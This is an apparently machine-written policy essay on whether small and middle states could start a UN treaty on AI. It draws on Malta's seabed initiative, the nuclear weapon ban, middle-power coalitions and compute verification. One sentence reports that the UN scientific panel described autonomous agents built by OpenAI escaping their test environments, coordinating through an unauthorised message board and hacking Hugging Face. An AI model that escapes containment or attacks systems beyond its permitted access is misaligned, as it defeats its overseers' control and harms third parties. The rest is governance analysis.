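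A state with no AI company can still have interests in how AI is governed. According to IANS, Balakrishnan also said that Singapore and its neighbours want access to the technology and open supply chains. A state that wants these things has reasons to avoid any rule that would annoy its suppliers. Malta had no mining company either, but a US congressman still suspected it of acting for the British.

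Better evidence comes from Costa Rica and Spain. In September 2024 UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The president of the General Assembly chose the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain as co-facilitators to lead the talks on how these would work. Co-facilitators write a draft, consult the member states and revise the text until governments can accept it. The two ambassadors worked through several drafts in 2025, and on 26 August the Assembly adopted the result, Resolution 79/325, without a vote.

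The resolution created two bodies:

- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They assess evidence on what AI can do and what risks it brings, and publish an annual report that must be relevant to policy without prescribing any.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to compare approaches. It met first in Geneva in July 2026 and is due in New York in 2027.

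The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make rules. Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated the negotiations under an existing mandate, so they did not start the process. Their role shows that governments will trust a small state and a middle power to lead the drafting, which can give them a great deal of influence over the wording. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The United States objected to the UN's role, and a more neutral sponsor would not have removed that objection.

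Russia's draft was put to a vote, although a text about the same two bodies had passed without one fifteen months earlier. The objections on record concern the draft's wording and the procedure. Some delegations may also have objected to Russia as the sponsor without saying so, but the record does not establish that.

### A crowded agenda

The main objection to the comparison is that Pardo raised a subject few governments had thought about, whereas AI is already prominent on the UN's agenda. Of the 194 delegations that spoke in the general debate of September 2026, 128 raised it, compared with five four years earlier. More of them spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights, as the Assembly's president noted in his closing remarks (Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate*, 2026).

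The major powers have been active too. In 2024 the Assembly adopted one resolution on AI sponsored by the United States and another sponsored by China. The Council of Europe opened its framework convention on AI for signature that September. On 23 September 2026 France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes AI governance as moving on three levels at once: groups of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's new institutions. A small state would therefore be adding a proposal to efforts already under way, and any government that dislikes the proposal can ask to wait for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

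The seabed was less neglected than heroic accounts of Pardo's speech suggest, and Malta's contribution was to turn ideas already in circulation into a short formal request. The 128 speeches did not produce an equivalent request on AI. The scarce thing now is probably a precise text, which a small state with a few good lawyers can write.

A small state would also have better help than Pardo, who relied on one book for his figures, because the scientific panel can give every delegation the same evidence. As the Assembly's session opened, the panel described how autonomous agents built by OpenAI had escaped their testing environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

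However, the 1970 declaration probably gained votes by leaving the boundary undefined, and a text that names a capability threshold gives each government something specific to reject. The seabed precedent favours a draft that is exact about the principle and the institution but leaves the disputed threshold for later, which is roughly how a framework convention works. Singapore has chosen a suitable form but has not yet published the contents.

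Early wording tends to last, although other states often weaken it. In 1988, Malta also asked the General Assembly to treat the climate as part of the common heritage of mankind. The Assembly instead called climate change a "common concern of mankind", and a version of that phrase opens the 1992 climate convention. The new wording kept the idea of a shared problem but dropped any suggestion of shared ownership. With AI, a small state would be trying to change terms that larger powers have been developing since at least 2024, so it would probably have less influence than Malta had over the seabed.

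### Other small states that tried

Two later cases suggest that Malta's success was not a lucky exception. In August 1989 Trinidad and Tobago requested an agenda item on an international criminal court, mainly to try drug traffickers. The Assembly referred the question to its legal experts that December, and in 1998 a conference in Rome adopted the court's statute by 120 votes to 7. By then the wars in Yugoslavia and Rwanda had given governments a much stronger reason to act, and the statute left out drug trafficking. The United States, China and Russia are not members of the court. Vanuatu, with about 300,000 people, took a narrower route by campaigning for the Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. More than 130 states co-sponsored the request, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus in March 2023. The court replied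 in July 2025 that states have a legal duty to protect the climate and may owe reparations if they breach it. The opinion is not binding, but Vanuatu did not need a treaty or a large emitter's signature to get it.

People remember these cases because they worked, but other attempts failed. Palau announced a similar request to the World Court in 2011, but it never reached a vote. Pardo's arms-trade resolution and his 1971 draft treaty also failed. Antarctica may be the closest parallel to a contested technology. In 1983 Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda put it on the Assembly's agenda, and Malaysia argued that the continent should be the common heritage of mankind. The states that already ran Antarctica under a 1959 treaty saw no need for a new regime, and for years most of them refused to take part in the votes. The item stayed on the agenda for over two decades without leading to negotiations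 on a replacement, and in 2011 Malaysia joined the existing treaty.

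## Could a treaty begun by small states bind those who build AI?

Nobody was mining the deep seabed in 1967, so Pardo was asking governments to give up something they did not yet have. An AI treaty would limit products that companies already own and sell. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time, are in a position similar to that of the states that ran Antarctica, which were already there when Malaysia proposed a new regime for the continent. An AI treaty would also bind only the states that joined it, and the two that matter most have shown little interest in joining.

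### Which parts of AI could be common heritage?

An AI model is a large file of numbers, produced by training on data, that the company that made it or anyone else who obtains it can copy at almost no cost. Once a mining ship lifts a nodule from the seabed, nobody else can have it, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Pardo's fear that the first to arrive would take everything therefore applies better to the chips that run the models than to the models themselves, since a chip busy with one company's work is not available to another. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes AI as information that people can share without loss, which depends on infrastructure that they can use up.

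Some writers reply that common heritage need not be about territory. In *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the "International Law Supremacy" Principle* (2018), Tzimas concedes that AI is hardly a space like the high seas, but argues that some things matter so much to humankind that states should govern them together. Tzimas would apply the principle to a middle stage, when AI systems are more than tools but not yet legal persons. At that stage, a company could not patent whatever its system invented, because the invention would not follow from the company's own programming.

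Buttigieg's *The Common Heritage of Mankind* extends the principle to cyberspace and the human genome. The genome is a useful comparison for AI because it is also information, and companies had already begun to claim it. Buttigieg cites a survey that found US patents claiming 4,382 of 23,688 human genes. In 1997 UNESCO's members unanimously adopted a declaration that calls the genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense". American patents on genes continued until 2013, when the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA. The court relied on American patent law, so the declaration had little to do with ending them.

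The principle suits some parts of AI better than others, and the moral case for it is strongest for the benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to gain materially from advanced technology. One of their reasons is that AI companies owe something back because they draw on knowledge built up over generations, deliberately and on an industrial scale. They separate this claim from any right to a say in governing the technology, whereas Pardo's trustee would have both distributed the money and made the rules. A treaty that covered only benefits would leave companies in control of their models, which might make it easier to negotiate. AI companies also already have revenue to share, while the International Seabed Authority has no mining revenue to distribute because commercial mining has not started.

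Scientific knowledge seems to fit the idea of common heritage, but free access to some of it could be dangerous. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that one of its drafters, René Cassin, thought of science as part of the common heritage of mankind. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) also quotes a commitment by UN members to develop and spread open AI models by 2030. But nobody can recall a published model. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, free access for everyone would conflict with Pardo's other requirement, joint management of how people use the heritage. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that developers may have to withhold dangerous knowledge and share the benefits in other ways.

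Computing power is scarce and physical, like the nodules, but the chips sit in private buildings on national territory, and no government is likely to hand them to a trustee. A treaty could more plausibly adapt the reserved-site rule in Part XI, which requires a mining applicant to give up half of the area it has surveyed. The builder of a very large data centre would similarly set aside some capacity for poorer countries.

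A ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work) comes closest to the situation of 1967, because nobody has superintelligence yet. But a ban would leave nothing to share, so it resembles the 1969 moratorium more than the common heritage principle. Several companies are also spending heavily to build superintelligence.

Calling AI the "common heritage of mankind" may lose a treaty's sponsor votes. The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied that phrase to the Moon and its resources, and the spacefaring nations all rejected the principle, as *A pragmatic approach to sovereignty on Mars* (2015) recounts. A small state that wants the substance of the principle would probably do better to ask for a levy or a computing fund without using the phrase.

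### Washington, Beijing and the companies

On 22 September 2026, four days before Singapore proposed its framework convention, President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would not join what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that Trump compared people who fear the technology to those who had warned about global warming. Trump also promised to encourage AI rather than restrain it, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

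This refusal is harder to overcome than Reagan's. Reagan accepted most of UNCLOS and listed his objections to Part XI, which negotiators could then address in the 1994 Agreement. Trump objected to international control itself, and redrafting clauses will not resolve that objection.

His administration does accept some limits when it negotiates them with its main rival. Later that week the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents, though *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify. In November Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement once as covering any military decision and once, much more narrowly,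 as covering only major operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

China is friendlier to the UN. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington meant China had changed its position, a foreign ministry spokesperson answered that the UN should be the "main channel" and that China would also keep talking to the United States (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). In the summer its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, had spoken of open-source cooperation and shared benefits, according to China Daily (2026). But China did not sign Norway and Finland's call for mandatory testing. A small state could probably win Chinese support for a text about sharing benefits, but support for inspections of Chinese laboratories would be harder to get.

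The companies are less hostile than one might expect. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September asking AI companies to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him. A treaty's sponsors could quote this support in Washington, but the companies give up little by offering it until a treaty sets a specific limit.

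In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) sees a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. A treaty can bind these companies only through laws that its member states pass. Members can set conditions for any model sold in their markets, wherever the company trained it, as the European Union already does, but they cannot forbid an American company to train a model in Texas.

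### The nuclear weapon ban

States without nuclear weapons have already made a treaty against the wishes of those that have them. Austria, Mexico and others took the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons through the UN, where 122 states voted to adopt it in July 2017. The Netherlands cast the only vote against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and has more than seventy members. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, and neither they nor any NATO member has joined. Britain, France and the United States announced that they did not intend ever to join and that the treaty did not change their legal obligations.

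The ban has not reduced the number of nuclear warheads. China had about 270 in 2017 and about 600 by 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Supporters answer that the treaty works by making the weapons disreputable, which takes time. Some investors have responded, including the Dutch pension fund ABP, which said six months after the vote that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons.

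Supporters can also point to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, yet the open trade in these mines almost stopped. Many of the treaty's members had mines to destroy, however, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have all withdrawn since 2025 because they felt threatened.

An AI treaty without the United States and China would look more like the nuclear ban, since few of its members would have frontier models to give up. But its members would have more leverage than the ban's members do. Nuclear arsenals don't depend on foreign customers or suppliers, whereas American AI companies sell abroad and their chips depend on Dutch machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese factories.

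### Leverage outside the General Assembly

There are several strategies for using that dependence, mostly for middle powers, states that have economic weight but cannot compete with the United States or China in building the most advanced AI.

The most confrontational is a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence, without waiting for either superpower to consent. Alex Amadori is one of the researchers behind it. It would work in stages:

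1. The agreement takes effect once its members account for at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population.
2. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
3. If a state pursues dangerous research outside an agreed inspection system, all members raise the penalties together, from tighter export controls to sanctions, an embargo and finally complete economic isolation.
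4. In extreme cases members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

Each new member increases the disadvantages of staying out of the treaty. Its designers hope that one superpower will eventually see that it could isolate the other by joining.

The first threshold is within reach in theory. The European Union and India together have slightly more than a fifth of the world's output at market exchange rates and a little under a quarter of its people. But because the threshold is measured by wealth and population, the small states that dominate General Assembly votes would do little to help meet it.

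The coalition would be difficult to hold together because the United States could threaten or reward its members one at a time. Amadori conceded that the first version did not deal with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. The coalition's leverage over the supply chain is also temporary, since the same group of researchers expects the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a handful of years. The self-defence clause seems the weakest part, because the UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and few governments would accept that training a model is one. Both likely targets also have nuclear weapons.

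Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that middle powers bargain with the United States. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, which could leave the rest of the world with a tiny share of the economy. It therefore argues that middle powers should help Washington compete with China and, in return, demand access to the best models on the same commercial terms as American firms. They could host data centres and buy shares in AI companies. To make the demand credible, they would have to be willing to supply China with chips and chipmaking equipment instead. If they still fell too far behind, Forethought says they should insist that any superintelligence be built to refuse to help crush other countries.

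This plan is more likely to interest the US government, because it offers something the government wants. Its main aim is a share of the gains, and a slowdown is only an additional demand, so it would do little about the danger of people losing control of the technology. It also offers little to a state such as Malta, which has nothing comparable to sell. Singapore is better placed, since its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, has already invested in Anthropic.

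Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a group of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to build its own frontier models, and that each six months of delay would add another $100 billion. The group might include the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. It would need around three million advanced chips, which the United States could refuse to export. Leicht thinks the project probably will not happen, and prefers that allies secure access by supplying what American companies need. The project would let states without the technology take part, as the Enterprise, the Authority's mining company, was meant to do, but states proved unwilling to finance the Enterprise. If the project succeeded, it would give its owners a stronger voice in any negotiation, but also add another competitor to the race.

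*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) reverses Malta's order. The United States and China would agree first and then bring in everyone else, with sanctions if necessary. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in human extinction. The political will does not exist today, as the paper admits, but the two governments might still agree out of self-interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk both of war between the great powers and of losing control.

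If an agreement comes about that way, small and middle powers could still write some of its terms. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that they can supply neutral wording for rules that each rival already has reason to follow, such as human control over lethal force. The content of the November agreement between Trump and Xi fits this argument, but the two leaders reached it directly, and there is no sign that they needed a neutral party to word it.

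### Twenty-seven years is too long

If the convention that Singapore proposed in 2026 took as long as UNCLOS did after Pardo's speech, it would enter into force in 2053. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimated in March 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median estimates for when AI will be able to automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Those forecasts may be wrong, but the convention would arrive in time only if they were at least 20 years too early.

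States can conclude a treaty faster when it requires less of them. The General Assembly opened talks on a climate convention in December 1990, and the convention was in force by March 1994. But it contained no binding limits on emissions, and the first such limits took effect only in 2005, without the United States. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, states took five months to agree on a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents, and it entered into force a month later. A convention on reporting AI incidents could plausibly follow that example, particularly after a serious accident.

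Resolutions and norms can also have effects before a treaty exists, though the evidence from the law of the sea is mixed. Many states adopted 200-mile economic zones while the conference was still negotiating. In 1985, in a case between Libya and Malta, the International Court of Justice found that the zone was already part of customary law, nine years before UNCLOS took effect. The 1969 moratorium on mining had much less influence. Companies have held off since then, but low metal prices and high costs explain that better than the moratorium does.

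Governments adopted the economic zones early because each gained a stretch of sea. The moratorium called on the leading states to hold back while others gave up nothing. An interim resolution on AI would therefore be most likely to succeed if it set rules that governments would want to follow whatever their rivals did, such as reporting accidents. A resolution calling on the leading states to stop training larger models would probably fail as the moratorium did.

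### What inspectors would have to check

Seabed mining is fairly easy to observe, because a company needs a large ship that stays over one site for months and then has to land its ore somewhere. The Authority knows where The Metals Company wants to mine, and its difficulty is that the United States does not accept its rules. With AI, inspectors would often struggle to establish the facts, to a degree that depends on which part of AI a treaty covers.

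| What the treaty covers | What someone would have to check | Compared with seabed mining |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing of benefits | Company revenue, and the money or access that poorer countries receive | Similar, since both rely on company accounts |
| Scientific knowledge | Whether companies publish what they have promised | Harder, because outsiders cannot see what a company withholds |
| Computing power | How many advanced chips exist, where they are and who uses them | Somewhat harder, because smugglers can move chips |
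| A ban on certain systems | What the chips are training, and what researchers are working on | Much harder, because similar machines do permitted and forbidden work |

The Australian Institute of International Affairs objects that nobody can inspect a model the way one inspects a reactor. Scher and colleagues would inspect the chips instead, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Their proposed agreement would require monitoring of any training run that uses more than 10²² total arithmetic operations and prohibit runs above 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would apply to models well behind the current best.

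This method becomes less effective every year as better algorithms let developers build equally capable systems with less computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. That is far more intrusive than anything the International Seabed Authority does, and the United States and China would each have to allow it in their own laboratories.

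A coalition might not need every country's consent. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could detect and deter important states that stay outside a treaty if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers have a strong position in chipmaking, but American companies design most of the advanced chips and run the largest cloud services. Taiwan, which makes most of these chips, is not a UN member and ordinarily cannot join UN treaties.
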